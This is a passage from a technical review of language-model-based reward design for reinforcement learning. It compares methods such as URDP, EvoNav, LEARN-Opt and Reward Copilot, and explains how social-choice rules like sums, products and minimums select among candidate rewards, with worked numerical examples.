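Some of the smaller differences in the table may be noise. The means of 5.20 and 6.40 have standard deviations of 1.46 and 1.86, so five searches are too few to show that the log analyser helped. The gap between GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on the same test is harder to attribute to chance.

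Two of the initialiser's five groups were already Pareto solutions, one favouring prompt service and the other low energy use. The other three didn't meet the requirements. This is useful for external selection because the user gets two different compromises without further search, but ERFSL has no rule for choosing between them. The search ends when a group meets the user's numerical thresholds, so the user must know in advance how much data loss is acceptable.

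The evidence comes from one simulated task, which the researchers took from their own earlier work. A short follow-up by Xie, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *ERFSL*, repeats the same table without adding a task. The hardest test involved one enormous error in a single weight, and its effects were easy to recognise. Correcting several weights that affect one another, each wrong by a factor of two or three, might be harder. The number of rounds measures how soon a search reached an acceptable policy, but not how good a policy it could have found.

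### Leaving the numbers to an optimiser

Yang and colleagues go further and take most of the numerical tuning away from the language model. They ran Eureka with DeepSeek-V3 and examined the cases where its results got worse from one round to the next. This happened in 23% of Isaac tasks, by their count, and in 75% of those cases the language model had changed only the weights and other numerical settings. On a humanoid task it kept alternating between a few settings and never settled. (They report 1% for their own method. Isaac has only nine tasks, so these percentages probably refer to runs or rounds.)

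Their method, URDP, has an outer loop in which the language model writes components and an inner loop in which an optimiser sets the weights. Before any training, a program checks how often each component has a close match among the other candidates. It gives each component an uncertainty score:

U = 1 − (number of candidates with a matching component) / (number of candidates)

If 12 of 16 candidates reward closeness to the target, that component has U = 0.25. A penalty that appears in only one candidate has U = 0.94. The program removes candidates that have the same components as another, because the optimiser would otherwise tune the same weights twice. It also allows more training runs for candidates with unusual components, which may contain useful new ideas. The score measures only agreement between candidates, so if the language model made the same sign error in 12 of them, the faulty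 component would still have a low uncertainty score.

The inner loop uses Bayesian optimisation, a standard way to tune settings when each trial is expensive. After each training run, the optimiser updates a statistical model that predicts the success rate for weights it hasn't tried, together with a margin of error. It then tries the weights with the largest expected improvement over the best result so far. URDP adjusts this by multiplying the expected improvement by

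exp(−Σ Uⱼ(θⱼ − θⱼ*)²)

where θⱼ is the proposed weight for component j and θⱼ* is its weight in the best result so far. Moving a weight by 1 multiplies the expected improvement by 0.78 if U = 0.25, and by 0.39 if U = 0.94. The optimiser therefore makes smaller changes to the weights of unusual components. This rests on the assumption that success changes only gradually with those weights, which may not hold for every task.

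The comparison covered 35 simulated robot tasks in three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Human-written reward | Eureka | URDP | Training runs, Eureka | Training runs, URDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isaac (9 tasks, normalised score) | 1.00 | 1.61 | 3.42 | 68.7 | 39.5 |
| Dexterity (20 tasks, success rate) | 45.9% | 46.6% | 67.5% | 80.1 | 57.8 |
| ManiSkill2 (6 tasks, success rate) | 43.4% | 44.9% | 79.2% | 98.7 | 32.3 |

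On the Isaac scale, a score of 0 matches a policy trained directly on the success measure, and 1 matches the human-written reward. The scores compare the methods at equal numbers of training runs, while the last two columns show how many runs each method needed to reach its own best result. Yang and colleagues report a 132% improvement over Eureka on Isaac, but the scores in their table give 113%.

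Another version kept components and weights separate but had the language model tune the weights. It did worse than the version with the optimiser, which suggests that the optimiser accounts for part of the improvement. The adjustment for uncertainty seems to matter less, since URDP matched ordinary Bayesian optimisation on the Isaac tasks with 80% as many trials.

ERFSL's results look more favourable to language models, since GPT-4o corrected a 500-fold error in about five rounds. But Xie and colleagues measured how quickly the weights became good enough, whereas Yang and colleagues measured how good the weights could get with a fixed number of training runs. A language model may be good at detecting that the energy penalty is far too large but poor at choosing between weights of 0.3 and 0.4.

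The division of labour is incomplete in practice. URDP's printed feedback prompt instructs the language model to leave numerical optimisation alone, but a few lines later it instructs the model to rescale any oversized component.

A larger limitation is that the optimiser can improve only a single number, which in URDP is the success rate. If objectives conflict, someone has to decide how to trade them off before tuning starts.

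### Making evaluation cheaper

Training a full policy on every candidate is the most compute-intensive part of a search. *EvoNav* (Zhao, Hua and colleagues, 2026) reduces this computation by running low-compute tests on candidates before any full training. Its robot must cross a 12-metre square among up to 20 moving people, who avoid one another but not the robot.

EvoNav starts with eight candidate rewards and evaluates them in three stages:

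1. **Recorded paths.** No policy is trained. The researchers have 100 recorded scenarios with ten robot paths in each. A fixed rule ranks the paths, placing success above partial progress and progress above collisions. The program checks whether the candidate reward ranks them in a similar order. The language model then revises the candidates over ten generations.
2. **Short training runs.** A small policy trains on each candidate for 8,000 steps. The language model reads several measurements of its behaviour and edits the reward. This happens 16 times.
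3. **Full training runs.** A full policy trains on each candidate for 10 million steps, and the language model makes further edits. This happens three times.

The score for the recorded paths is the average Spearman correlation between the two rankings. It is 1 when the orders are identical and −1 when they are exactly opposite. A reward function that ranks a collision above an arrival will score badly, and computing the score takes only a few minutes. All 128 short runs together take about a million steps, a tenth of one full run. According to the paper's text, only a small subset of candidates reaches full training, but in the pseudocode all eight do, which would make 24 full runs.

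Zhao and colleagues compared the final rewards on the same type of policy. CrowdNav++ is an existing navigation method with a hand-written reward, and CARD is an earlier language-model method that filters candidates before full training. These are the results when the simulated people could change direction unexpectedly:

| Reward | Success | Collisions | Timeouts | Intrusion time (lower is better) |
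|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdNav++ | 89.35% | 7.88% | 2.77% | 4.18 |
| Eureka | 86.71% | 10.03% | 3.26% | 7.26 |
| CARD | 91.35% | 6.12% | 2.53% | 7.20 |
| EvoNav | 93.22% | 4.47% | 2.31% | 7.71 |

EvoNav had the most successes and the fewest collisions. It did worst on intrusion time, the share of time the robot spends in the predicted paths of nearby people. Its figure is nearly twice that of the hand-written reward. This trade-off might be acceptable in a warehouse but not in a hospital, where the robot would keep cutting in front of patients.

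EvoNav's success rate was already 92.93% after the short training runs, and full training added only 0.29 percentage points, which is within the margin of error. Collisions fell from 5.85% to 4.47%, but timeouts rose from 1.35% to 2.31%, so the robot seems to have exchanged one kind of failure for another. One possible reason is that, in the pseudocode, the language model receives the success rate but not the separate rates for collisions and timeouts, so it can't tell the two apart from the feedback.

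EvoNav cost $4.81 in total, compared with $18.02 for CARD. It used 9.2 hours of GPU time to CARD's 36, and although it used ten times as much language-model text, that text was cheap. In a separate test of different language models, success rates ranged from 86.2% with GPT-4o mini to 91.2% with the open model gpt-oss-120B, a wider gap than the one between EvoNav and CARD.

All of this depends on whether the low-compute tests favour the same candidates as full training would. Zhao and colleagues show that the spread of scores looks similar at each stage, especially in the last two. That is weak evidence, because two stages could have the same spread and still rank the candidates in opposite orders. A rank correlation between stages would show whether the rankings agree. Zhao and colleagues say a correlation of 0.5 would indicate useful guidance, but they don't report the measured values.

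The printed starting reward also has faults. Its progress term depends on how far the robot has moved from its starting point and ignores the goal. The code also uses the last coordinate of the robot's position as its radius. If the experiments used this code, the search recovered from a poor start, but the printed code may differ from the code that was run.

EvoNav's search measures each candidate's success, travel time and intrusion separately. The language model then reads these measurements and produces the final ranking, so no stated rule determines how much extra intrusion is acceptable for a higher success rate.

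## Scoring each candidate on each objective

A pipeline needs a number for every candidate on every objective before it can replace a language model's ranking with a stated rule. This number is a selection score, which Verma and colleagues call an alignment score.

Some objectives are easy to score, such as avoiding collisions, which a robot simulator can count. "Prioritise older mothers" is harder because it doesn't define "older". For clauses like this, the Social Choice Language Model has two alternative scorers: one uses simulation and the other prompts a language model for a rating. It also has separate scorers for side effects.

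### Scoring by simulation

The simulator scorer works in four steps:

1. For each clause, the program runs the Decision-Language Model on that clause alone. This produces a reward function for, say, older mothers only, which serves as a yardstick.
2. The program simulates the policy that results from each candidate reward.
3. It adds up the reward that this policy would have earned under the yardstick. The candidate determines who gets the calls, and the yardstick only measures the result.
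4. It compares this total with the total for the default policy, which comes from the unmodified reward.

The score for a candidate on one clause is

score = (candidate's total − default policy's total) / default policy's total

Both totals are scored relative to the default policy. A score of 0.15 means the candidate's policy earns 15% more, and a negative score means it earns less.

The division is necessary because the language model can write yardsticks on very different scales. In an invented example, the low-income yardstick gives 1 point per engaged week and the older-mothers yardstick gives 10. A candidate raises the first total from 200 to 230 and the second from 500 to 550. The second gain is larger in points, but dividing each gain by its starting total gives scores of 0.15 for low-income mothers and 0.10 for older mothers.

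Relative scores also favour small groups. Ten extra engaged weeks add 0.10 to the score of a group that starts with 100, but only 0.01 to the score of a group that starts with 1,000. A user who cares equally about every mother might not want this.

The pipeline still uses reflection to choose each measure, but each of these searches involves only one clause, so the language model doesn't have to resolve a conflict between groups.

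### When the yardstick is wrong

A language model writes the yardstick for each clause, so an error in it affects every candidate's score on that clause. For example, the printed answer for young mothers rewards a level of schooling. Used as a yardstick, it would give the highest scores to candidates that helped women with that schooling, whatever their age. Running more simulations would make the scores more precise, but they would still measure help to the wrong group.

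The same language model also writes the candidates. If it misreads "young mothers" the same way in both tasks, the faulty candidate will score well and the mistake won't show in the scores.

Even without a mistake, the score depends on details of the yardstick that the request leaves open. Verma and colleagues print engagement figures for two candidates written for a request to favour highly educated women. Under the second candidate, engagement is higher among graduates (29.36 against 21.13), among postgraduates (65.93 against 60.89) and across all women (958.58 against 861.95). If we treat the first candidate as the baseline, the second gets quite different scores under three plausible yardsticks:

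| Yardstick | Score of the second candidate |
|---|---|
| 1 point per engaged graduate | 0.39 |
| 1 point per engaged graduate or postgraduate | 0.16 |
| 1 point per engaged woman, plus 1 more if she is a graduate | 0.12 |

The policy is the same in each row. The third score is low because most of the points come from women the request didn't mention, which dilutes the gain among graduates. Such a yardstick is plausible, since one printed answer for the synthetic data gives every engaged agent 2 points and the favoured group at most 1 more. If a rule adds the scores for two clauses, the one with the diluted yardstick will influence the result less.

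The published version of *Balancing Act* bounds the loss that noisy scores can cause. Verma and colleagues assume that each measured score lies between α times the true score and the true score divided by α, where α is at most 1. The chosen candidate then falls short of the best achievable combined score by at most a fraction 1 − α², whether the rule uses the sum, the minimum or the geometric mean. With α = 0.9, the loss is at most 19%. The bound contains α² because noise can lower the best candidate's score by a factor of α and raise another candidate's by a factor of 1/α.

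This result covers modest errors in otherwise sensible scores. It assumes that all scores are positive, but a simulator score is negative whenever a candidate leaves a group worse off than the default policy. If the scores measure the wrong group, α could be close to zero, and the guarantee would then allow almost any loss.

### Asking a language model for a rating

The language-model scorer rates every candidate on every clause, without needing a predefined measure. For each rating, the program gives the language model the candidate's code, the clause and a table of simulated engagement by group, and asks for a number from 1 to 5.

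Verma and colleagues introduced this scorer because simulation can take a lot of computation and because a poor measure makes the simulator's scores unreliable. The language model also has more information, since it can detect from the code that a candidate rewards an education band instead of an age band, and the table gives engagement for every group, including those that a measure would leave out.

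It is less clear whether the language-model scorer saves computation. It still needs a simulation of every candidate, because the table comes from that simulation. With 20 candidates and two clauses, it also needs 40 ratings per request. A yardstick takes about 25 queries, since each of its five rounds uses four queries to write rewards and one to choose among them. The experiments used 12 composite prompts built from six clauses, so six yardsticks could serve all of them. By this count, the simulator scorer needs about 150 extra queries and the language-model scorer 480. The main bottleneck in generating the candidates was the limit on queries to Gemini Pro, so this difference could matter more than the time spent on simulation.

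The simulator's extra computation can also be small. If the program records each mother's state in each week, it can apply a new measure to that record without simulating the policy again.

The rating scale also makes ties a problem. The sum of two ratings has only nine possible values, from 2 to 10, so at least three of 20 candidates must have the same sum. The minimum has only five, so at least four candidates must share one. Several candidates may therefore tie for first place, and Verma and colleagues don't describe a rule for breaking ties. The simulator can distinguish a 12% gain from a 14% gain, although some of that difference may be noise.

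The ratings are also hard to interpret. A candidate rated 4 doesn't necessarily help a group twice as much as one rated 2, but a rule that adds or multiplies ratings treats them as amounts. The described inputs don't include the default policy's table, and without it the language model can't tell whether a group gained or lost. Each query covers only one candidate, so the language model may judge some candidates more strictly than others.

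In Verma and colleagues' experiments, the simulator scorer led to better choices than the language-model scorer.

### Scoring side effects

A reward that favours one group can also have unintended effects on groups defined by other features. In one of Verma and colleagues' examples, a reward for low-income women reduced engagement among highly educated women, because income and education are correlated. The user can add a clause such as "do not change the utility distribution for education", where utility means weeks of engagement.

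The program scores this clause with the earth mover's distance. If we picture each distribution as piles of earth, the distance is the least work needed to turn one into the other, where work is the amount moved times how far it moves. Here is an invented example with three education levels, which shows each level's share of all engaged weeks:

| Education | Default policy | Candidate X | Candidate Y |
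|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 30% | 40% | 40% |
| Middle | 40% | 40% | 30% |
| High | 30% | 20% | 30% |
| Distance from default | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Both candidates move 10% of engagement to women with low education. Candidate X takes it from the high group, two levels away, so the distance is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. Candidate Y takes it from the middle group, one level away, so the distance is 0.1. A measure that counted only how much engagement moved would give both candidates the same score.

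For ordered groups, a program can compute the distance from running totals:

distance = Σ |running total under the candidate − running total under the default|

Candidate X's running totals are 0.4 and 0.3 after the low group, and 0.8 and 0.7 after the middle group. Each pair differs by 0.1, so the differences add up to 0.2.

This measure suits features with a natural order, such as age or education. It has no obvious meaning for language or phone ownership unless someone decides how far apart the categories are. It also ignores direction, so it penalizes a shift towards less educated women as much as an equal shift towards more educated women. This matches the clause, but a health worker might welcome the first shift and object to the second.

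Total engagement also varies from policy to policy, but the standard form of the distance compares distributions with equal totals. Verma and colleagues don't say how they handle this. If the program converts the figures to shares, as in the example, a policy that cuts everyone's engagement by 20% has a distance of zero.

A total-utility clause can detect a drop in overall engagement. Its score starts from the sum of all agents' engagement under the candidate's policy. The clause is useful when the favoured group responds poorly to calls, because sending that group more calls can then reduce the total.

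### Putting side effects on a 0-to-1 scale

Distances and total engagement have different units, so Verma and colleagues rescale both to run from 0 to 1. They name this step without printing a formula. The standard one is

score = (x − lowest x) / (highest x − lowest x)

where x is the candidate's raw figure, and the lowest and highest figures come from the pool of candidates. For total engagement, a higher figure is better, so the formula works as it stands. For a distance, a lower figure is better, so the program has to reverse the score:

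score = (highest x − x) / (highest x − lowest x)

Suppose a third candidate, Z, has a distance of 0.5. Then Y scores 1, X scores (0.5 − 0.2) / (0.5 − 0.1) = 0.75, and Z scores 0. Without Z in the pool, X would score 0, even though its policy would be the same.

The rescaled score measures how a candidate compares with the rest of the pool, not whether its side effects are acceptable. If every candidate caused a large shift, the least bad one would still score 1. If total engagement ranged only from 998 to 1,000 weeks, the lowest candidate would score 0 for a loss that hardly matters. Rescaled scores also cover the whole range from 0 to 1, while a simulator score for a favoured group may be only 0.1 or 0.2, and this difference in scale can change which candidate wins.

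### Metrics written from a task description

People designed these side-effect scores, but a language model could do that job too. Cardenoso and Caarls (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, introduced LEARN-Opt, a search for robot-control rewards that doesn't require a human-written measure of success. In place of the success measure and source code that Eureka uses, it takes a written description of the system and a one-sentence goal, such as "Make the ant run forward as fast as possible". (The "ant" is a simulated four-legged robot.)

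The search begins with a language model that writes eight candidate rewards. A program trains a policy on each one, tests it, and records the robot's observations and actions in a table with named columns. LEARN-Opt then creates its own metrics:

1. A planner, which is a language model with its own prompt, reasons about what good behaviour would look like and proposes a measurement.
2. A coder, also a language model, turns the measurement into Python code that computes a number from the recorded table.
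3. The coder writes a second function that ranks the candidates by this number.

The two functions form an analyser. LEARN-Opt builds three analysers this way, each with one metric. Each analyser picks one candidate, and a majority vote decides the winner. The winner's code and metric values then go into the next prompt, and the language model writes eight variations. This continues for five iterations with the same analysers.

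Because the analysers are ordinary code, they take little compute to run after the first batch and apply the same standard each time. But a bad metric also stays in place for the whole search. The vote offers some protection if one analyser is wrong, but less if the language model has misunderstood the goal in the same way three times.

To check the votes, Cardenoso and Caarls compared LEARN-Opt's choice with the best candidate under a human-written metric, across 150 sets of candidates. Agreement improved with more analysers, up to about three, and fell when each analyser used more metrics. The second result is a concern for problems with several objectives, because an analyser with several metrics has to combine them in a ranking function written by a language model. However, each human-written metric in this test measured only one quantity, so the extra metrics may simply have been irrelevant.

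The vote isn't designed to balance objectives either. A user might want a robot that is both fast and steady. If two analysers happened to measure speed and one measured steadiness, speed would win the vote, even though nobody had decided that it mattered more.

### How LEARN-Opt compared with Eureka

Cardenoso and Caarls ran each method ten times on five simulated tasks, using the small language model GPT-4.1 nano for their main experiments. They then trained new policies on each final reward with four random seeds that the search had not used, and scored these policies with human-written metrics. Eureka had used the same metrics during its search, which should have given it an advantage.

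| Task and metric | Hand-written reward | Eureka, best of ten | LEARN-Opt, best of ten | Eureka, average | LEARN-Opt, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole: squared angle error × 1,000 (lower is better) | 4.80 | 4.52 | 3.40 | 5.02 | 5.59 |
| Hover at a point: distance from it (lower is better) | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| Ant: forward speed | 7.04 | 7.82 | 8.07 | 5.55 | 5.30 |
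| Humanoid: forward speed | 5.79 | 5.90 | 5.42 | 3.99 | 4.46 |
| Open a cabinet: share of time steps with the drawer open | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.07 | 0.15 |

LEARN-Opt's best reward beat the hand-written one on four of the five tasks, and beat Eureka's best on three. Many of these gaps are small compared with the variation between seeds. On the cabinet task, for example, the standard deviations are 0.35 for LEARN-Opt's best reward and 0.25 for Eureka's. Cardenoso and Caarls trace Eureka's poor result on this task to a mismatch between the goal and the source code in its prompt, so that result isn't good evidence about the metrics.

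On average, both methods did worse than the hand-written reward on every task, so a user who ran either search once would probably have done better with the hand-written reward. Cardenoso and Caarls conclude that a user needs to run the search several times to find a good reward. Each search trains at least 40 policies, so ten searches take at least 400 training runs.

Running LEARN-Opt several times also brings back the need for a metric to choose among the final rewards. Cardenoso and Caarls identified the best of the ten rewards with the human-written metrics that LEARN-Opt is meant to do without. Each run builds its own analysers, so scores from different runs aren't directly comparable. A user without a human-written metric would need another way to choose, perhaps by applying one set of analysers to all ten rewards or by watching the robots. The experiments don't show how well either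 would work.

### What a human metric adds

One version of LEARN-Opt used the human-written metrics during the search, which tests their value more directly. On the ant task, the average speed rose from 5.30 to 7.01, about the same as with the hand-written reward, and the standard deviation across searches fell from 2.50 to 0.41. The average distance from the hovering point fell from 0.75 to 0.46. The averages barely changed for the humanoid and the cabinet, and the result for balancing a pole got worse. The two versions' best results were similar on most tasks, so a human metric seems mainly to make any one search more likely to produce a good result, at least on some tasks.

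A better language model might narrow this gap. In a comparison of several models, the only setup that beat the hand-written reward on the humanoid task used GPT-4.1 nano to write rewards and the larger GPT-4.1 mini to evaluate them. This is one result on one task, but it suggests that on a limited budget, it may be worth spending more on evaluating rewards than on writing them.

LEARN-Opt's main advantage is that it can search for a reward when nobody has written a metric or when the source code is unavailable. The five tasks are a weak test of this, because each goal has one obvious quantity to measure, such as speed or distance. People also wrote the system descriptions, partly from the source code. In the description for balancing a pole, they even defined "upright" as an angle of zero, which is almost the metric itself.

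A language model given the instruction "Prioritise low-income and older mothers" would have to decide which incomes are low, which ages are old, and whether to count total engagement or gains over the default policy. A person who writes the metric can also get these decisions wrong, but has to make them openly. If a language model makes them, the user may not notice that they were made.

The user could check the metrics before the search uses them. In the Social Choice Language Model, each metric is a single line of Python, and a request with two clauses needs only two metrics. A health worker who doesn't read Python could check a plain description, such as "one point for each engaged week of a woman over 50", and correct the age before the program scores all 20 candidates.

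## Choosing one candidate from the scores

Once every candidate reward has a score on every preference clause, a program can pick a winner, but someone has to choose the rule it uses. Verma and colleagues take their possible rules from social choice, the field that studies how to turn many people's preferences into one decision. They treat each clause as a voter, each candidate reward as an option, and a clause's score for a candidate as how much that voter likes it.

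Each clause in the user's request counts as one voter, so a request to favour low-income mothers and older mothers has two voters, however many mothers belong to each group. An older mother with a low income counts towards both scores, and a high-income young mother counts towards neither. Because the user's wording sets the number of voters, someone who asks to favour "poor mothers, mothers in the lowest income bracket and older mothers" gives income two of the three votes, perhaps without meaning to.

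### The p-mean and its three main cases

A social welfare function combines a candidate's scores into one number, and the candidate with the highest number wins. Verma and colleagues use a family of these functions called the generalised p-mean:

f(s) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

Here n is the number of clauses, s₁ to sₙ are the candidate's scores, and p is a setting no greater than 1. The lower p is, the more the lowest score counts. Three settings give familiar rules:

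- Utilitarian (p = 1): the formula gives the ordinary average, so the highest sum wins.
- Nash (p = 0): the formula breaks down at exactly 0, but close to 0 it approaches the geometric mean, so the highest product wins.
- Egalitarian (p = −∞): only the lowest score counts, so the highest minimum wins.

*Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (Kim, Moondra et al., 2025) notes that this is the only family of social welfare functions that meets several standard conditions, including monotonicity (raising a score never makes the result worse) and symmetry (it doesn't matter which clause got which score).

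The three rules can lead to different choices even with a small pool. In this invented example, each score is a group's engagement divided by its engagement under the default policy, so 1.40 means 40% more engagement.

| Candidate | Low-income mothers | Older mothers | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.40 | 0.90 | 2.30 | 1.260 | 0.90 |
| B | 1.12 | 1.10 | 2.22 | 1.232 | 1.10 |
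| C | 1.25 | 1.02 | 2.27 | 1.275 | 1.02 |

A has the highest sum, although older mothers lose 10% under it. C has the highest product, and B has the highest minimum. No candidate dominates another, so the scores alone can't determine which rule is right. For settings between these rules, A wins when p is above about 0.31, C wins when it is between about −3.4 and 0.31, and B wins when it is below about −3.4. A user couldn't guess these boundaries from the request.

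A user who cares more about one clause can give it a weight. Verma and colleagues give the formula for the utilitarian rule, which becomes a weighted sum. If older mothers get a weight of 1.5, C has the highest sum, and with a weight of 2, B does. Multiplying scores by weights doesn't work for the product and minimum rules. Doubling every candidate's score for older mothers doubles every product, so the order stays the same. Under the minimum rule, doubling that score makes it less likely to be the lowest, so the extra weight would protect older mothers less. Instead, each score should be raised to the power of its weight for the product rule and divided by its weight for the minimum rule.

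A simulator runs each policy many times, so the program must either average each clause's score over the runs and then apply the rule, or apply the rule to each run and average the results. Suppose a policy scores 10 for poorer patients and 0 for older patients in half its runs, and the reverse in the other half. Both average scores are 5, so their minimum is 5, but the minimum in every run is 0. If the rule is the sum, the order makes no difference. Kim and colleagues recommend averaging first when a policy will run many times, and applying the rule first when a single run matters most. Verma and colleagues average first.

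### Ratios and percentage changes

The same three candidates look different when scored as percentage changes from the default policy. The next table adds a fourth candidate, H, which harms both groups.

| Candidate | Low-income mothers | Older mothers | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +40 | −10 | 30 | −400 | −10 |
| B | +12 | +10 | 22 | 120 | 10 |
| C | +25 | +2 | 27 | 50 | 2 |
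| H | −20 | −10 | −30 | 200 | −20 |

A still has the highest sum and B the highest minimum, because subtracting the same amount from every score doesn't change either ranking. The product ranking does change. Among the first three candidates, B now has the highest product instead of C. Once H is added, H has the highest, because two negative scores multiply to a positive number.

Verma and colleagues define the p-mean only for strictly positive scores, but their simulator scorer can return negative ones. The published version of their paper still has this mismatch and doesn't explain how the program handles negative scores. The mismatch could have affected their results for the Nash rule, which did slightly worse than the sum.

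One easy repair is to multiply ratios, which stay positive as long as engagement does. Kim and colleagues do this. They assume that every reward is above zero and, in their health example, plot results on a scale where 1.0 is a baseline policy. The other easy repair is to discard any candidate that leaves a group worse off, then multiply the gains. This is closer to the bargaining theory of the mathematician John Nash, in which both sides must do at least as well as they would without a deal.

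The two repairs lead to different choices in the example, since ratios favour C and gains favour B. B gives older mothers about 8% more than C on the ratio scale, but five times as much when measured as a gain. Choosing where zero lies is therefore part of choosing the trade-off.

### When the winner depends on the losers

When scores are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, each score depends on the rest of the pool, so adding a candidate can change which of the others wins. In the following example, the pool starts with J, K and L, and a later round of the search adds N.

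| Candidate | Raw scores | Rescaled without N | Sum | Rescaled with N | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| K | 1, 10 | 0.1, 1 | 1.1 | 0.025, 1 | 1.025 |
| L | 10, 2 | 1, 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.25, 0.2 | 0.45 |
| N | 40, 0 | not in pool | | 1, 0 | 1 |

L wins at first. Adding N stretches the first scale from 10 to 40, which shrinks L's score on it from 1 to 0.25. K then wins, even though K and L haven't changed and N doesn't win. Social choice theorists would say the rule violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives. In a language-model search, the irrelevant alternative may well be a badly written reward function with one extreme effect.

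Scores relative to the default policy don't have this problem, because the default policy stays the same whatever else is in the pool. Verma and colleagues rescale only their scores for side effects. A user could avoid the problem with those scores too by fixing the ends of the scale before the search. For example, 1 could mean no shift in who benefits, and 0 could mean the largest shift the user would tolerate.

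Mixing rescaled and unrescaled scores also makes side effects count differently under each rule. Under the sum, moving from the worst side effect in the pool to the best adds one point, as much as a 100% gain for a favoured group. Under the minimum, a favoured group's gain of 0.1 or 0.2 will usually be the lowest score, so the side effect rarely matters. Under the product, the candidate with the worst side effect scores zero overall, even if that side effect is small.

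### How far noisy scores can mislead the rule

The bound of 1 − α² on the loss from noisy scores holds because the p-mean is monotonic and because multiplying every score by a positive number multiplies the p-mean by the same number (homogeneity). The limits on the error in each score, α and 1/α, therefore also apply to the combined score.

Let T be the candidate that is truly best and W the one that wins on the measured scores. The proof has three steps:

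1. Noise can lower T's combined score by at most a factor of α, so measured f(T) ≥ α × true f(T).
2. W won, so measured f(W) ≥ measured f(T).
3. Noise can raise W's combined score by at most a factor of 1/α, so true f(W) ≥ α × measured f(W).

Combining these gives true f(W) ≥ α² × true f(T), so the maximum loss is 19% when α = 0.9 and 51% when α = 0.7. The actual loss can be close to the maximum. For example, with α = 0.9, if T has a true value of 1.00 but measures 0.90, and W has a true value of 0.82 but measures 0.91, then W wins and the loss is 18%.

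For ratio scores, the guarantee can still allow a result worse than the default policy, which scores 1. If the best candidate has a combined score of 1.15 and α = 0.9, the bound guarantees a score of only 0.81 × 1.15 = 0.93. In this example, α would have to be above about 0.93 to guarantee a result at least as good as the default.

The assumption stops making sense for percentage changes near or below zero. If a true gain of 1% is measured as 2%, the error is one percentage point, but α is 0.5 and the bound allows a 75% loss. If the true score is −10 and α is 0.9, the measured score would have to be at least −9 and at most −11.1, which is impossible.

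The bound also compares W only with other candidates in the pool, so it doesn't cover the loss from better rewards that the language model never wrote.

### Setting limits before ranking

The simplest alternative to a p-mean is to choose the candidate with the highest score on one objective, ignoring the others. Eureka does this with its success measure. This method works if the other objectives hardly vary between candidates or tend to improve with the chosen one. When objectives conflict, it selects the candidate that most favors the chosen objective over the others.

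The user can also discard candidates that break a limit and then rank the rest. If the limit is that neither group may do worse than under the default policy, A drops out and C has the highest sum. A limit lets the user protect a group without saying what its losses are worth. But a loss of 0.1% rules out a candidate just as a loss of 30% does, so a very good candidate can drop out for a difference that may be noise.

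In *Reward Copilot for RL-driven Systems Optimization*, Tandon, Mishra and colleagues combine limits with a ranking of objectives to tune computer systems such as databases, where faster processing may use more memory. They argue that Eureka is hard to use there because its success measure is as difficult to write as the reward, whereas clients can usually state their requirements. For each metric, the client specifies a minimum or maximum, whether higher or lower is better, and a rank.

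The search follows the same loop as Eureka's, with 10 candidates per round, but two tests replace the success measure:

1. Feasibility. An evaluation scores 1 if the policy breaks none of the client's limits and 0 otherwise. Candidates with an average above 0.70 go through.
2. Ranking. Every remaining candidate meets every other one. The program compares each pair on the top-ranked metric, and a candidate that is better by at least n% wins. If the gap is smaller, the program moves to the next metric. The candidate with the most wins overall is the round's best.

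The feasibility test is looser than its name suggests, since a policy can pass even if it breaks the limits in more than a quarter of evaluations. The margin in the second test makes sense because it stops a trivial lead on the top metric from outweighing a large loss on the next one, but it can also produce a cycle. Suppose the margin is 5%, higher is better on both metrics, and three candidates score (100, 30), (104, 20) and (108, 10). The first beats the second, and the second beats the third, because each pair is too close on the first metric and is decided on the second. But the third beats the first, because 108 is more than 5% above 100. Each candidate then has one win. Tandon and colleagues don't give a rule for breaking this tie or report which margin they used.

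The margin can change the result even without a cycle. The table lists the winner among A, B and C under each rule, using the ratio scores.

| Rule | What the user has to decide | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score for low-income mothers | Which objective counts | A |
| Highest sum | Weights, if any | A |
| Highest product | Whether to multiply ratios or gains | C with ratios, B with gains |
| Highest minimum | Whether the two scales are comparable | B |
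| Highest sum with no group below the default | The limit | C |
| Ranked comparison, older mothers first | The ranking and the margin | B with a 5% margin, C with a 10% margin |

Tandon and colleagues tested Reward Copilot on two tasks. One was balancing a pole on a moving cart, with limits on how soon the pole fell, how far it leaned and how far the cart moved. The other was tuning four settings of the Redis database system. Reward Copilot scored about as well as Eureka on a standard success measure and met the client's requirements significantly more often. The second result isn't surprising, because Eureka's search did not use those requirements.

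Neither task is a hard test of the ranking. The Redis specification has only one metric, an average of at least 9,500 requests per second, so there was no trade-off to resolve. On the pole task, a policy that keeps the pole upright will usually do well on the other metrics too. Tandon and colleagues, who present the work as preliminary, describe the resulting policies as Pareto-optimal but offer no proof. Two candidates within the margin on every metric can tie even if one dominates the other.

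### Letting a person compare the candidates

People can often say which of two outcomes they prefer without being able to write a formula for their preference. REvolve relies on this when its evaluators choose between driving videos. A health worker could similarly choose between two tables showing who benefits. Twenty candidates make 190 pairs, which is too many to compare, but a program can remove the dominated candidates first. If four remain, there are only six pairs.

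When several people vote on pairs of candidates, the majority preferences can also form a cycle. Suppose one health worker ranks the candidates A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the group still needs a rule to choose a candidate.

A program could also show one person the entire Pareto front and let them choose. Kim and colleagues object that the front is usually large and takes a lot of computation to find, and that it doesn't correspond to any particular idea of welfare, so the person gets no guidance on how to weigh one group against another. Size and computation are smaller problems for a pool of 20 candidates. If the scores on different objectives were unrelated, an average of 3.6 of the 20 would be on the front with two objectives, and 7.3 with three. Both averages would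 be higher if the objectives conflicted.

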